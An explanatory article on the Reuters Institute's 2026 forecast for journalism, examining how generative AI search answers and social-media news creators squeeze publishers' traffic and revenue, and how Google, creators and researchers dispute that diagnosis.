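# Generative AI and news creators as twin threats to publishers: the Reuters Institute's 2026 predictions

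## The January 2026 report and how news organisations earn money

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, publishes a forecast for the news industry each year. The 2026 edition, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, came out on 12 January. Nic Newman, who wrote it, helped found the BBC News website, consults for news companies and has produced such forecasts for almost 20 years. He argues that two forces will put further pressure on news organisations during the year. Generative AI, software that composes text, images or sound on request, gives people a quicker way to find and condense information. Creators, who build a following on services such as YouTube and TikTok, are drawing audiences towards news led by personalities and away from institutions that many people find less relevant and less authentic.

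For the forecast, Newman surveyed news executives, interviewed people in the industry and obtained traffic figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to news sites. He added his own predictions, which he concedes contain "a significant element of speculation". Much of the text covers other subjects, including political attacks on the press, deepfakes and the use of AI inside newsrooms.

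### The survey of executives

Most of the numbers people quote from the forecast come from the survey. It was open only to people Newman invited, and 280 completed it between 18 November and 20 December 2025. All held senior editorial, commercial or product posts at publishers, meaning organisations that produce news under their own name, including broadcasters. Among them were 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors, and 51 heads of digital or innovation. They worked in 51 countries and territories, but most came from the United Kingdom, the rest of Europe and the United States. Of the respondents, 52% worked for organisations with a print background, 22% for publishers that began online, 19% for broadcasters, and the rest for news agencies and other media.

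Newman calls the 280 respondents a strategic group of industry leaders and "not a representative sample". They were not chosen at random from the world's publishers, so there is no way to calculate how far their answers differ from those of publishers in general. The sample is also small, and a fifth of it is only 56 people. The mix of organisations matters too, because a public broadcaster funded by a licence fee has less to lose from a fall in website visits than a newspaper funded by advertising.

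Comparisons between years need care too. Newman and Cherubini (2025) surveyed 326 news leaders, also in 51 countries, for the previous edition, *Trends and Predictions 2025*. A figure that differs between editions may therefore reflect different respondents as well as changed opinions.

The Google News Initiative, Google's programme of support for journalism, backed the publication of the 2026 forecast. This is a possible conflict of interest, because Google also runs the search engine whose AI features worry publishers most. Its influence is hard to see in the results, though. The executives expect visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, and Newman reports their fears about Google at length. The respondents also have a reason to describe the damage as large, because publishers are suing AI companies or negotiating payments from them. Their answers are good evidence of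 what the people running news companies fear and plan, but much weaker evidence of what readers do.

Only 38% of the executives told Newman they were confident about the prospects for journalism in the year ahead, down from 60% in the 2022 edition. The share who were not confident rose from 10% to 18% over the same period, and the remaining 44% took neither position. 53% were confident about their own company's business prospects, about the same as a year earlier.

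The 22-point fall reflects more than the effects of AI and creators. The Reuters Institute finds three main reasons for it in the respondents' written comments: uncertainty about AI and the loss of visibility in search and social media, a sense that traditional media are losing touch with younger people, and politicians who ignore or denigrate journalists. Some respondents also pointed to the loss of American aid money, which is unrelated to AI or creators. The US government froze more than $250 million in assistance in early 2025, and independent outlets in countries with little press freedom closed as a result.

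The 15-point gap between confidence in journalism and confidence in one's own firm may be partly ordinary optimism about what one controls. But Newman also found that upmarket publishers that sell subscriptions, and whose readers come straight to their sites, could see a route to long-term profit, while those that depended on advertising and print were worried.

### How a visit becomes revenue

That pattern follows from the way publishers turn readers into money. The simplest case is display advertising, the banners and boxes around an article. Advertisers usually pay a price per thousand times that an advertisement appears, so a publisher's income from a group of visits is roughly:

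visits × pages per visit × advertisements per page × (price per thousand ÷ 1,000)

In an invented but plausible example, a publisher's site receives a million visits, with 1.5 pages per visit and four advertisements per page. That produces six million advertising views, which earn $30,000 at $5 per thousand. If visits fall by a third and nothing else changes, income immediately falls by a third too. In native advertising, a sponsor pays for an article or video in the style of the publication. The publisher can negotiate a fee for the whole package, but the fee still depends on the size and kind of audience it can offer.

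Subscriptions take longer to turn a visit into income. A typical newspaper site lets a newcomer read a few articles, asks for an email address, sends newsletters, and eventually asks for payment. Most visitors never pay. Suppose one visit in 5,000 leads to a subscription at $10 a month, and the average subscriber stays for two years. The same million visits then bring in 200 subscribers and $48,000, but spread over a long period. Memberships work similarly, except that supporters often pay to keep a site going rather than to get past a paywall. Because existing subscribers keep paying, a publisher that loses visits from search may see little change in its subscription income for months. Income falls later, when too few new subscribers join to replace those who cancel.

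Most large publishers want both kinds of income. When Newman asked about revenue priorities for 2026, 76% of commercial publishers named subscriptions and memberships, 68% display advertising, 64% native advertising and 54% events. (These figures count executives who see a source of income as important. They are not shares of revenue.)

Advertising and subscription sites both benefit from referrals, which are visits that begin with a click on another service. An advertising site earns a little from each referral, while a subscription site can reach readers who have never gone to it directly, without paying for marketing. The alternative is a direct audience of people who open the publisher's own site, app or newsletter unprompted, which takes years to build.

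Search referrals rested on an exchange in which publishers let Google's crawler, the program that reads and copies web pages, collect their articles, and Google listed the pages with a headline, a line or two of text and a link. *Consultation* (2026), from the United Kingdom's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that Google Search accounts for 37% of online referrals to a set of news and press publishers, more than all other third-party sources combined. The figure is based on only 13 responses to the CMA's requests for data, so it describes a sample of experience in Britain, not worldwide. Since the other third parties together account for less than 37%, the CMA's total must also include visits that no third party sent.

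The CMA made its final decision on Google's use of publishers' content on 3 June 2026. One benefit it expects from the rules in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) is that publishers can keep "the web traffic needed to monetise content". The CMA uses the word "publisher" more broadly than the news industry does, to mean anyone who makes content available on the web, so its rules cover recipe sites and shops as well as newspapers.

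Social networks once offered a similar bargain. A publisher posted links on Facebook or Twitter (now X), and people followed them to its site. This traffic had already shrunk before most publishers began to worry about AI answers. In Chartbeat data obtained by the Reuters Institute, referrals to news sites from Facebook fell by 43% and those from X by 46% over two and a half years. Newman links the decline to these services showing people more video from strangers, chosen by an algorithm, and fewer posts that link elsewhere. A publisher can reach a large audience in such a feed and still get few visits to its site.

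### What stands between the reader and the site

Google has put AI-written answers into search in two forms. An AI Overview is a summary placed above the ordinary results, so a person who finds the answer there may not need the links below. Analysts call a search that ends without a visit to any website a zero-click search. AI Mode is a separate conversational search that gives answers in text with links and lets the user ask follow-up questions.

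AI Overviews and AI Mode are less separate than they were when Newman wrote. In May 2026 Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a change that lets people ask a follow-up question inside an AI Overview and go straight into AI Mode. Google said AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode made up a small share of all searches, 6.8% in October, according to data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. Goodwin attributes AI Mode's growth to AI Overviews. This matters when reading any study that treats the two features as alternatives, because some people in AI Mode got there through an Overview.

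An AI chatbot is a standalone assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in conversation. In January Newman put ChatGPT's audience at around 800 million people a week. ChatGPT puts its sources behind a small citations button, so readers have to look for the original article. The difference between a chatbot and AI Mode can seem small to users, but it matters legally in Britain. The CMA treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Google's search service, where it has found that Google has entrenched market power, and treats the Gemini assistant as a product outside that service.

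Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles and videos that Google shows on Android phones and in its own app without the user searching for anything. It matters most to publishers in countries where Android dominates. The CMA counts Discover as part of Google's general search service but leaves out the separate Google News app. Readers therefore need to check what statistics on "Google traffic" include. The CMA's 37% combines Search and Discover, while Chartbeat's figures for the January forecast separate them.

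News creators are harder to define than any of these products. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) uses the term for individuals or groups who publish mainly through social and video networks and have "some impact on public debates". The Institute sorts them into those who comment, investigate, explain or cover a specialist subject. Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News presenter who now broadcasts online, is a commentator. Hugo Travers, known as HugoDécrypte, explains politics and world affairs to young French audiences. A looser group includes comedians, musicians, actors and gamers who occasionally take up political subjects.

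More than two-thirds of the executives Newman surveyed worry that creators take time and attention away from publishers, but some creators work for publishers. When the Institute asked people in Germany and the Nordic countries to name news creators, many of those named were journalists or presenters from established media. One was Jan Böhmermann, a satirist with a weekly programme on the German public broadcaster ZDF. Time spent watching him on a social network may therefore count towards creators in one table and broadcasters in another.

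### The survey of audiences

The Institute's annual Digital News Report is the largest regular survey to ask audiences, rather than executives, whether their habits have changed. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 97,500 people online in 48 markets, roughly 2,000 in each, between mid-January and the end of February. The Reuters Institute published its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) on 16 June. The June findings come from different respondents than the January ones, but the teams overlap, since Newman led the first 14 editions of the Digital News Report and is still a co-author.

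YouGov set quotas for age, gender and region in every market, and for education in all but five, so that each sample resembled the population on those points. It also set quotas for past vote in 13 markets, including the United States and much of Western Europe. These are still non-probability samples, because respondents were not drawn at random with every adult having a known chance of selection. As the Reuters Institute's *Methodology* explains, this rules out a conventional margin of error. As a working rule, the Institute treats differences of two percentage points or less as not meaningful, including changes over time. For example, a rise from 10% to 12% in weekly use of chatbots for news in one country would not be good evidence of a real change.

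An online survey also misses people who are seldom online. It tends to under-represent older and less affluent people, and so to overstate digital habits and understate the use of television, radio and print. The Reuters Institute expects the distortion to be small in Northern and Western Europe, where more than 95% of people typically use the internet, and large in India (70%) and South Africa (78%). In those two countries, and in Kenya and Nigeria, the results describe younger English-speakers rather than the whole population. YouGov interviewed nobody over 50 in Kenya or Nigeria. This bias matters more for creators than for most subjects because young people with phones are the most likely to follow them, so very high figures from African markets are probably overstated.

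Survey answers also depend on what respondents remember doing last week, and the Institute warns that these answers do not always match actual behaviour. Someone who reads an AI summary above search results may not remember it as news, or as AI-generated. Web-tracking data, which record people's browser activity, often give different figures for the same habit.

During the 2026 fieldwork, the Institute found a problem with how the questionnaire presented social and video networks, so it asked those questions again in every market in the second half of March. It also repeated some questions about paying for online news in the United States, where the original answers had given a figure of 13%. The Digital News Report uses the later US figures, but other publications may still carry the original ones.

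## Why publishers see AI and creators as one squeeze

In the Reuters Institute's January forecast, Newman describes generative AI and news creators as "two powerful forces" that will squeeze the news media further, though a chatbot and a YouTube commentator have little in common as products. *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, Newman's summary for a trade magazine, calls them "twin threats". The case for pairing them is that each puts pressure on publishers separately, and one makes the other harder to escape.

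### How AI turns ordinary news into a commodity

Much news is a commodity, a product that buyers treat as the same whoever supplies it. When a central bank changes interest rates, dozens of publishers report the decision within minutes, and a reader who only wants the new rate has no reason to prefer one of them. A search engine would still have sent that reader to a publisher's site, but an AI answer gives the rate directly. A publisher cannot prevent this by blocking AI companies' crawlers, because other sites report the same fact.

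Practical articles are even more exposed. Service journalism helps readers do something, such as choose a vacuum cleaner or find out what is on television tonight. Evergreen content, such as a travel guide, stays useful for months or years. Both suit search well because people look for them all the time. In the Reuters Institute's *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?*, a podcast about the forecast, Newman says AI systems already have the data behind weather and travel news and can deliver it effectively. Some of the material in chatbots' answers originally came from publishers.

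Executives therefore told Newman that newsrooms should do less of this work and more of what software cannot do. He reports their answers as net scores. Each is the percentage who said "more important" minus the percentage who said "less important", leaving out anyone who chose neither.

| Kind of work | Net score |
|---|---|
| Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting | +91 |
| Analysis and explanation | +82 |
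| Community-building, such as live events | +75 |
| Human stories | +72 |
| Fact-checking and verification | +63 |
| Opinion and commentary | +55 |
| Evergreen content | −32 |
| General news | −38 |
| Service journalism | −42 |

A score of +91 means that nearly all the executives agreed, since at least 91% must have said "more". The negative scores are more ambiguous. General news would get −38 if 38% said "less" and nobody said "more", but also if 69% said "less" and 31% said "more". So most executives may want to cut general news, or most may want to leave it alone. Newman also presents the answers as plans to scale back, although he asked what would be more or less important for newsrooms to focus on in the era of AI. An executive can think general news is less important for the industry and still keep the staff who write it.

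Martin Schori, head of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, expects AI platforms to keep copying and repackaging publishers' work. He wants to respond with journalism that "can't easily be summarised in the three bullet points". Taneth Evans, head of digital at the Wall Street Journal, wants publishers to "double down on the things that make us valuable and unique". A reporter who goes to a flooded town brings back facts that no AI system could have assembled from existing text, but a chatbot can still summarise the story once it is published. The publisher keeps the detail, the voice and any habit its readers have of returning. Stefan Ottlitz, the outgoing chief executive of Der Spiegel, told Newman that publishers would also need strategies for being found and keeping users. News agencies can focus on distinctive journalism only to a limited extent, because they sell general news to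 other media.

General news scored low partly because executives expected the damage from AI Overviews to spread. In January, Google largely kept AI Overviews off searches about hard news, perhaps because of the risk of invented facts, and publishers that specialised in lifestyle and utility content were the most likely to have suffered. On average, executives forecast a 43% fall in search traffic, but around a fifth expected to lose more than 75% and a few expected to lose less than 20%.

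Three-quarters of them also expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to have a large or very large effect on publishers within three years. Unlike a chatbot, a news agent can gather stories before the user asks for anything. Newman's examples were Huxe, an app that uses the user's email and calendar to produce an audio briefing with the day's news, and OpenAI's Pulse, which presents a briefing on cards. People who get their news from such briefings may never choose between publishers, as they can when search results name several.

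Publishers would lose information as well as visits. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?*, from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, warns that publishers have little control over how AI tools summarise their coverage and cannot see who reads it. Bots might become their main readers. Advertisers pay to reach people, and Newman asks whether a page that an AI browser summarises for its user should count as a human visit.

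### Why feeds favour individuals

Creators also put pressure on publishers. In the January survey, 70% of executives were concerned that creators take time and attention away from publishers' content, and 39% worried about losing their best journalists to independent work.

Newman links falling social referrals to platforms' move towards videos from strangers, which also intensified this competition. A newspaper with two million followers once had a ready audience, but a recommendation feed shows each viewer whichever video seems most likely to keep them watching. Meta disclosed in a court filing that people spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends and family. A publisher's followers now matter less, and an unknown creator can reach millions if enough people keep watching.

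Individuals can more easily make videos that stop people swiping. In the style Newman describes, the presenter grabs attention quickly and looks the viewer in the eye, with jump cuts and text over the picture. One person can try a tone, drop it when the numbers fall and try another the next day. A newspaper has a house style, several layers of editors and grim stories that people would rather scroll past. *Mapping News Creators and Influencers across 24 Countries* (2025), an earlier Reuters Institute study, found that traditional media in Britain still held a good share of attention on Facebook and X but struggled on TikTok and Instagram, which reward short, visual storytelling.

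Creators also have lower costs. Someone in a bedroom can now make professional-quality video, and platforms offer successful creators a share of advertising, subscription options and sometimes direct commissions. Political commentators, the type of creator that respondents in the 2025 study named most often, don't need to gather news. To use invented figures, a commentator and an assistant who cost $120,000 a year and earn $3 per thousand views would break even at 40 million views. A newsroom that costs $5 million a year would need almost 1.7 billion views at the same rate, though a real newsroom has other income. Few creators earn much, and many burn out, but publishers still have to compete with whichever ones are succeeding at the moment.

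Journalists have the same financial incentive to leave. A columnist with a loyal following can go independent and keep subscription income that once helped to pay for colleagues. The economist Paul Krugman left the New York Times and now writes on the newsletter platform Substack, and the BBC has lost the presenter Amol Rajan to the creator economy. Publishers may be speeding this up, since 76% of executives plan to have their journalists behave more like creators. Cross-Kovoor (2026) warns in the trade publication VideoWeek that people with a stronger connection to a journalist than to the publication may not stay when the journalist leaves. Many followers of Dave Jorgenson, who made the Washington Post's TikTok videos, went with him when he set up on his own.

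### Where the two pressures meet

Publishers complain that AI companies and creators both build on reporting without paying for it. According to CJR, many AI companies use news coverage without consent, credit or compensation. Creators who explain the news to young audiences largely remix what mainstream outlets have published, and commentators react to it. The complaint is stronger against AI companies, because newspapers have always followed up one another's stories and their own columnists comment on news that other people broke. Explainers also reach young people who might otherwise miss the news altogether. The economics are still the same in both cases, since publishers pay for reporting that competitors can use without that expense.

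AI services and creators can both come between publishers and their readers. Someone who hears about a court ruling from ChatGPT or a podcast host may never learn which newspaper reported it. The newspaper loses the visit, and any habit the person forms is of going back to the app or the host.

AI also lets creators produce more. Newman mentions Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's Sora, which generate images and video that creators can use to illustrate stories. A former editor of Cycling News runs Velora Cycling, a specialist news site, alone, using AI to select images, tag articles, write social media posts and help with drafts and fact-checking. Newman says such an operation would previously have needed a large team.

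Publishers' plans bring the two pressures closer together. Executives intend to put less effort into old-style Google search optimisation (−25), Facebook (−23) and X (−52), and more into YouTube (+74), TikTok (+56) and Instagram (+41). "If creating text no longer costs anything, that brings brutal new competition," Christof Zimmer, chief product officer of Der Spiegel, told Newman. Moving from search to video, which looks safer, means competing where creators are strongest. The 2025 study found that YouTube is their most important platform. Publishers that make this move also still depend on Google, which owns YouTube.

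Video may not be safe from AI either. Newman says that, in theory, viewers are more likely to watch a well-made video in full than to settle for a summary. But AI can process video easily, so any protection the format gives publishers will depend on people enjoying watching it. In one of his examples, the New York Times used AI to transcribe thousands of podcasts and videos after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and finished its investigation in two weeks. Similar investigations had taken a year or more.

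Original reporting seems to address both problems, which helps explain the +91. AI systems depend on others to gather the news, and few creators investigate. But one reason creators don't, according to the 2025 study, is that there is very little money in newsgathering and long investigations. Publishers would face the same problem. The +55 for opinion, by contrast, points towards commentary, where creators already have some of their largest followings.

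### The publishers in the middle

Newman predicts "something of a barbell effect". At one end, publishers offer human reporting and voices that people cannot get elsewhere. At the other, they use AI to produce a lot of content at low cost. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has more than 30 "AI-assisted reporters", who use a tool that drafts up to 30 stories a day for them to check and supplement. Publishers in between could lose both audience and revenue.

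A mid-sized general newspaper that depends on advertising is the kind of publisher most likely to be squeezed by both AI and creators. It pays people to write its stories, so its costs are higher than an automated rival's. Readers can find similar stories in many other places, so it can't rely on subscriptions. AI answers reduce its visits from search, and creators attract the young people it needs to replace its ageing readers.

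The barbell prediction has no data behind it, and publishers at the automated end look less secure than it implies. A publisher that uses AI to produce general news cheaply is selling something close to what chatbots give away. Newsquest has some protection because it covers local matters that few others report, so it is partly a distinctive publisher too. At the human end, only a few publishers, especially in Northern Europe and North America, told Newman they were doing better than ever.

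### Politicians who go around reporters

Powerful people used to need publishers to reach the public, which gave publishers another advantage over new creators. Newman argues that declining engagement and low trust have led many politicians to conclude that they can do without the news media. A politician who refuses a newspaper interview gives up that newspaper's audience, and loses less by refusing when the audience is small. This part of the squeeze has much more to do with creators than with AI.

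Politicians can bypass journalists by talking to friendly podcasters. Before the 2024 election, Donald Trump courted Joe Rogan, a comedian with one of the most popular podcasts in the United States, and the Nelk Boys, a group of YouTubers. Hosts like these have no professional duty to challenge a guest, and a long, relaxed conversation suits a candidate who wants to seem likeable.

Politicians can also host their own shows. In January Newman suggested that a sitting national leader might do so during the year, and in April Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, released the first episode of a YouTube series called Forward Guidance. Canadaland's *Mark Carney, YouTuber* (2026) describes a tightly scripted video reminiscent of Franklin Roosevelt's fireside chats, the radio talks he used to speak directly to voters in the 1930s and 1940s. Sweden's prime minister launched a podcast in the middle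 of an election campaign. In Resonans' *How politicians are taking control*, Nils Gustafsson, a political scientist at Lund University, says podcasts attract politicians because they give them control of both the message and the format.

Politicians who bypass the established media are not always avoiding scrutiny. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government tightly controlled mainstream outlets, so the opposition leader Péter Magyar used social media to accuse the ruling party of corruption in a personal, unscripted style. The Reuters Institute partly credits his social media presence for his victory over Orbán. The commercial result for a publisher is much the same whatever the politician's motive, because the interview appears on someone else's channel and the publisher's reporters can only write about it afterwards.

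### How far Newman takes the argument

Newman does not say that creators will replace publishers. He writes that most news creators do not compete with publishers directly and still rely on news providers for something to discuss. Egan, in *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?*, likewise calls them a complement to existing outlets, at least for now. The 70% of executives who fear the competition can still be right, because a two-hour show about a newspaper's scoop takes up time the viewer might have spent reading the newspaper, even though it is no substitute for the scoop. Maria Lorente Estrada, who runs the Latin American bureau of the news agency AFP, told Newman that her organisation was "learning from their agility" rather than treating creators as rivals.

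He also thinks traffic from search and AI services is unlikely to disappear completely, because not all content can be summarised easily and people still value reliable news and human stories. He said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the forecast that technology companies "do not hold all the cards". He thinks the terms on which they will use publishers' work, including licence fees, citations and shares of revenue, are still open to negotiation.

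## Why Google, creators and some researchers dispute the diagnosis

Google denies that its AI answers are drawing large numbers of visitors away from websites. Creators and the organisations that support them deny that creators are taking readers publishers would otherwise have kept. Some researchers, including Newman's own colleagues at the Reuters Institute, put more weight on a drift away from news that began before AI answers appeared in search.

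### Google's account of its clicks

Google set out its position most fully in August 2025 in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, a post by Liz Reid, the head of Google Search. Reid (2025) wrote that total clicks from Google's unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year", and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back to the results. She called outside reports of dramatic falls inaccurate, and said they often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses that occurred before the AI features launched.

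Reid says AI Overviews lead people to search more, ask longer questions and see more links on each page, which gives websites more chances of a click. By her account, someone looking up the date of the next full moon may take the answer and leave, as people already did when Google began showing sports scores, but people who want to understand a subject or buy something use the overview for an introduction and then click. She went further in an interview with Bloomberg in April 2026. According to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which a person opens a page, picks up one fact and leaves.

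Reid could be right about all of this even if newspapers are losing a lot of visits. Her total covers the whole web, and she wrote that changing habits were sending less traffic to some sites and more to others. She said the gains were going to forums, videos, podcasts and posts with "authentic voices", along with in-depth reviews and original analysis. Google therefore attributes newspapers' lost visits partly to people preferring the kind of content creators make, and Newman also names creators as a threat to publishers, alongside generative AI.

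Her claims also imply that the average search now produces fewer clicks, because searches have risen while clicks have stayed level. A study that finds people click less often when an AI Overview appears is consistent with this, since extra searches could make up the difference. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, so a comparison with the previous year could miss some of the initial effect there.

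The measure of quality also needs care, because the share of quality clicks can rise without any new visitors. Suppose a site gets 100 visits from Google, and 60 people stay while 40 go straight back. If an AI answer satisfies 30 of those 40, the site gets 70 visits, and the share of quality clicks rises from 60% to 86%. Reid also says that the number of quality clicks rose, not just the average quality. But a site funded by advertising could still lose revenue from the 30 missing visits, because someone who stays for ten seconds may still load the ads.

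By November 2026 Reid was distinguishing between websites that AI could easily replace and those it could not, with examples of each. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, quotes her as saying that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". The executives in Newman's survey made much the same distinction when they favoured original reporting over service journalism. They and Google disagree mainly about how much traffic is at stake.

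### What Google has and has not released

Reid gave only one figure in the post, stating that Google sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* noted that Google had not disclosed how many searches lead to a click or how many end with an answer on Google's own page.

On 17 July 2026 another Google executive, Nick Fox, wrote that AI features in Search alone were sending websites billions of clicks a week, according to PPC Land's *Google touts billions of weekly AI search clicks*. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, noted that nobody outside the company could check either the weekly or the daily count. The weekly figure is also not obviously large, since Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* put the monthly users of AI Overviews at more than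 2.5 billion in June. If "billions" meant five billion, each user would average at most two clicks a week.

Google has also added features meant to send people to websites. The main one for news is Preferred Sources, which lets users choose sites to see more often. In December 2025, Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* said people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources, and that people who pick a site click through to it twice as often on average. By May 2026 the number of sources had passed 345,000, and Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that Preferred Sources labels would appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode too. Google has also begun highlighting links from publications a user subscribes to, and in June it said it had put more links inside AI answers and added previews of the linked pages.

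The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, because people choose sites they already like and would probably click on them more often than other people do even without a label. The 345,000 figure counts sites. It doesn't measure how many people use the feature or how many visits it produces. The feature is also most useful to publishers with loyal readers, and those publishers depend least on search.

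For most of this period, publishers could not measure the effects themselves. Search Engine Journal observed in May 2026 that Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, did not report clicks from AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary results separately. On 1 December, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates (the share of appearances that lead to a click) to Search Console's AI reports. One report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and another covers AI features in Discover.

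Google said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a group of websites and found that this was not true of most of them, though he warns that his sites are not a fair sample. Between the two periods he compared, every site appeared more often in AI search features, while click-through rates fell on most.

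The new reports count the people who clicked on a link in an AI feature. They still cannot show how many people would have visited if the feature had not been there, which is what publishers most want to know. Wilson-Beales makes the same point about displaced traffic.

Google has some support from publishers. Le Monde reported no fall in its audience since AI Overviews launched in France (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). But the newspaper's app traffic and subscriber growth complicate the comparison. Readers who open an app don't pass through a search page, so a publisher can lose search visits while its total audience stays steady.

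A year-on-year fall in total clicks from Search to websites would count against Reid's claim of stability, but only Google has the complete record. Outsiders can more easily test the claim about bounce clicks by comparing how long people stay on a page when they arrive with and without an AI summary. An experiment described in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) found no measurable difference, which is evidence against Google's claim.

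### The people publishers did not reach

As a vice president at Vox, the American news site, Liz Kelly Nelson kept holding exit interviews with talented journalists who were leaving to work for themselves. In 2024 she founded Project C, which trains journalists to work independently on newsletters, YouTube and TikTok. She rejects the charge that creators distract people from real news, arguing that those people were not following it anyway. "If we take the creators away, they aren't going to come back," she said in Nieman Reports' *How Are Creator Journalists Reaching Audiences Traditional Media Miss?*. Her 15-year-old son gets his news mainly from YouTube, and she does not expect him ever to subscribe to a magazine.

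Vitus Spehar, who had no background in journalism, started the TikTok channel Under the Desk News in 2020 and now has about 4.5 million followers across TikTok and Instagram. Followers watched Spehar get ready for an interview with Joe Biden and helped choose the suit. In *Investigators, Explainers, Commentators* (Jordaan, 2025), Spehar argues that people who say they hate the mainstream media mostly dislike "the way it's packaged". If so, creators are bringing the work of news organisations to people who would otherwise refuse it. Adriana Lacy makes the commercial version of this argument in *Adriana Lacy on bridging journalism and influence* (2026), published by WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, where she calls creators "a distribution layer that newsrooms have never had".

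Nelson concedes part of the publishers' case, though. She says no creator loses sleep over the thought that the New York Times is taking their audience, "but the reverse is" happening. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that creators only reach people whom publishers had already lost. Creators could be reaching those people and also taking some of publishers' current audience, in which case the dispute is over how much of each they do. In *2026 Digital News Report out*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2026), a co-author of the Digital News Report, says the use of creators does not necessarily come at publishers' expense, since people who follow creators use more traditional media than average.

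Nelson also objects to treating all creators as commentators. She separates "creator journalists", who do reporting under recognisable ethical rules, from "news influencers" such as Joe Rogan, whom she calls the opinion section of the internet. Monique Madan, a former investigative reporter at the Miami Herald, published on Substack an investigation of an immigration detention centre in Florida, and the Herald then ran it. According to Journalism Atlas, a directory of independent journalists that Nelson helped to set up, Marisa Kabas spent a year in federal court to obtain footage. A television station then called her with three hours' notice, so in that case, at least, a traditional outlet was drawing on an independent reporter's work.

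These cases show that creators can do original reporting, but they aren't evidence that many do. The Atlas covers people who produce journalism, so it doesn't show how common they are among creators as a whole. The Reuters Institute found that creators seldom break stories themselves. Nelson accepts that large investigations still need organisations with several reporters and editors.

Nelson has a better answer to publishers who complain that creators lure away their staff. In CJR's *Pivoting to Creator* (2025), she says people left Vox because they wanted full editorial control and more reward for their work, and because they feared redundancy. Repeated layoffs had made independence look little riskier than a job. Some reporters in small American markets earn about $40,000 a year, which Nelson thinks a creator can match. On this account, publishers' own cuts cause part of the loss of staff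 that executives attribute to the creator economy.

Two findings would damage the creators' case. The first is that, among people tracked over several years, those who started following creators dropped news sites faster than similar people who did not. That would mean creators were displacing publishers. The second is that many of a platform's users returned to newspapers after it shut down, for instance because of a government ban on TikTok. Nelson predicts that they would not, so such a return would mean she was wrong about where they had gone.

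### Rules for people without an editor

A creator who works alone usually has nobody to check a story before it goes out. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, tried to address this in a study published with WAN-IFRA in September 2025. More than 15 creators interviewed for the study and an advisory board of over 25 people helped develop its guidelines. These are based on accuracy, integrity and transparency, and include practical checklists for video, audio and text. Net Influencer's *Study maps emerging news creator economy* describes a companion proposal to tag creators by subject, place, sourcing method and amount of commentary, so that audiences and funders can tell an investigator from a pundit.

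The three principles do not include impartiality. Many of the creators rejected traditional objectivity, and Nelson argues that younger audiences increasingly trust people who admit to having a position. Under the guidelines, creators can take sides but should be open about it and get the facts right. The study recommends that platforms add or restore on-screen text and external links, so that creators can correct mistakes in videos and show where their claims came from.

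The Google News Initiative funded the study, and many news creators earn their money on Google's YouTube. *Rise of the 'news creators' tracked by FT Strategies* (Mayhew, 2025) is sponsored content that FT Strategies produced with the trade publication Press Gazette. In it, George Montagu, the consultancy's head of insights, says publishers should see creators as an opportunity to collaborate. He also says many creators told him that publishing something inaccurate would feel like betraying their audience. These creators are probably sincere, but those who agree to help write a code of conduct are unlikely to be typical.

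Project C has helped produce another tool for people who need to judge creators from outside. Lenfest Institute's *The Creator Journalism Trust Framework* (2025) sorts behaviour into green, yellow and red. A creator rated green moderates discussion among followers and avoids publishing just to be first. A creator who corrects errors only under pressure, with no clear process, is rated yellow and needs further review. An accompanying checklist, Lenfest Institute's *Show you're trustworthy* (2025), describes credible creators as filling gaps in local coverage and has a version for funders.

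Both schemes are voluntary, and the problem they address is common. Trusting News' *In creator vs. journalist discourse* cites a UNESCO finding that 63% of influencers lack rigorous fact-checking procedures. The risk of error grows when creators move from commentary to investigation. In December 2025 Nick Shirley, an American YouTuber, posted a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. It drew more than 100 million views, Vice President J. D. Vance promoted it, and federal investigations followed, although the Reuters Institute notes that the evidence was limited. The guidelines would lose much of their value if creators who adopted them made as many errors as those who did not.

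### Where governments control the press

The creators' case is stronger in countries where established outlets cannot report freely. In Turkey, the government controls around 90% of the national media, according to a Reporters Without Borders estimate cited by the Reuters Institute. The five creators Turkish respondents named most often all criticise the government, and many of the country's creators are journalists who can no longer work freely in mainstream newsrooms. In India, the two most-mentioned creators, Dhruv Rathee and Ravish Kumar, are known for criticising Narendra Modi's government on YouTube.

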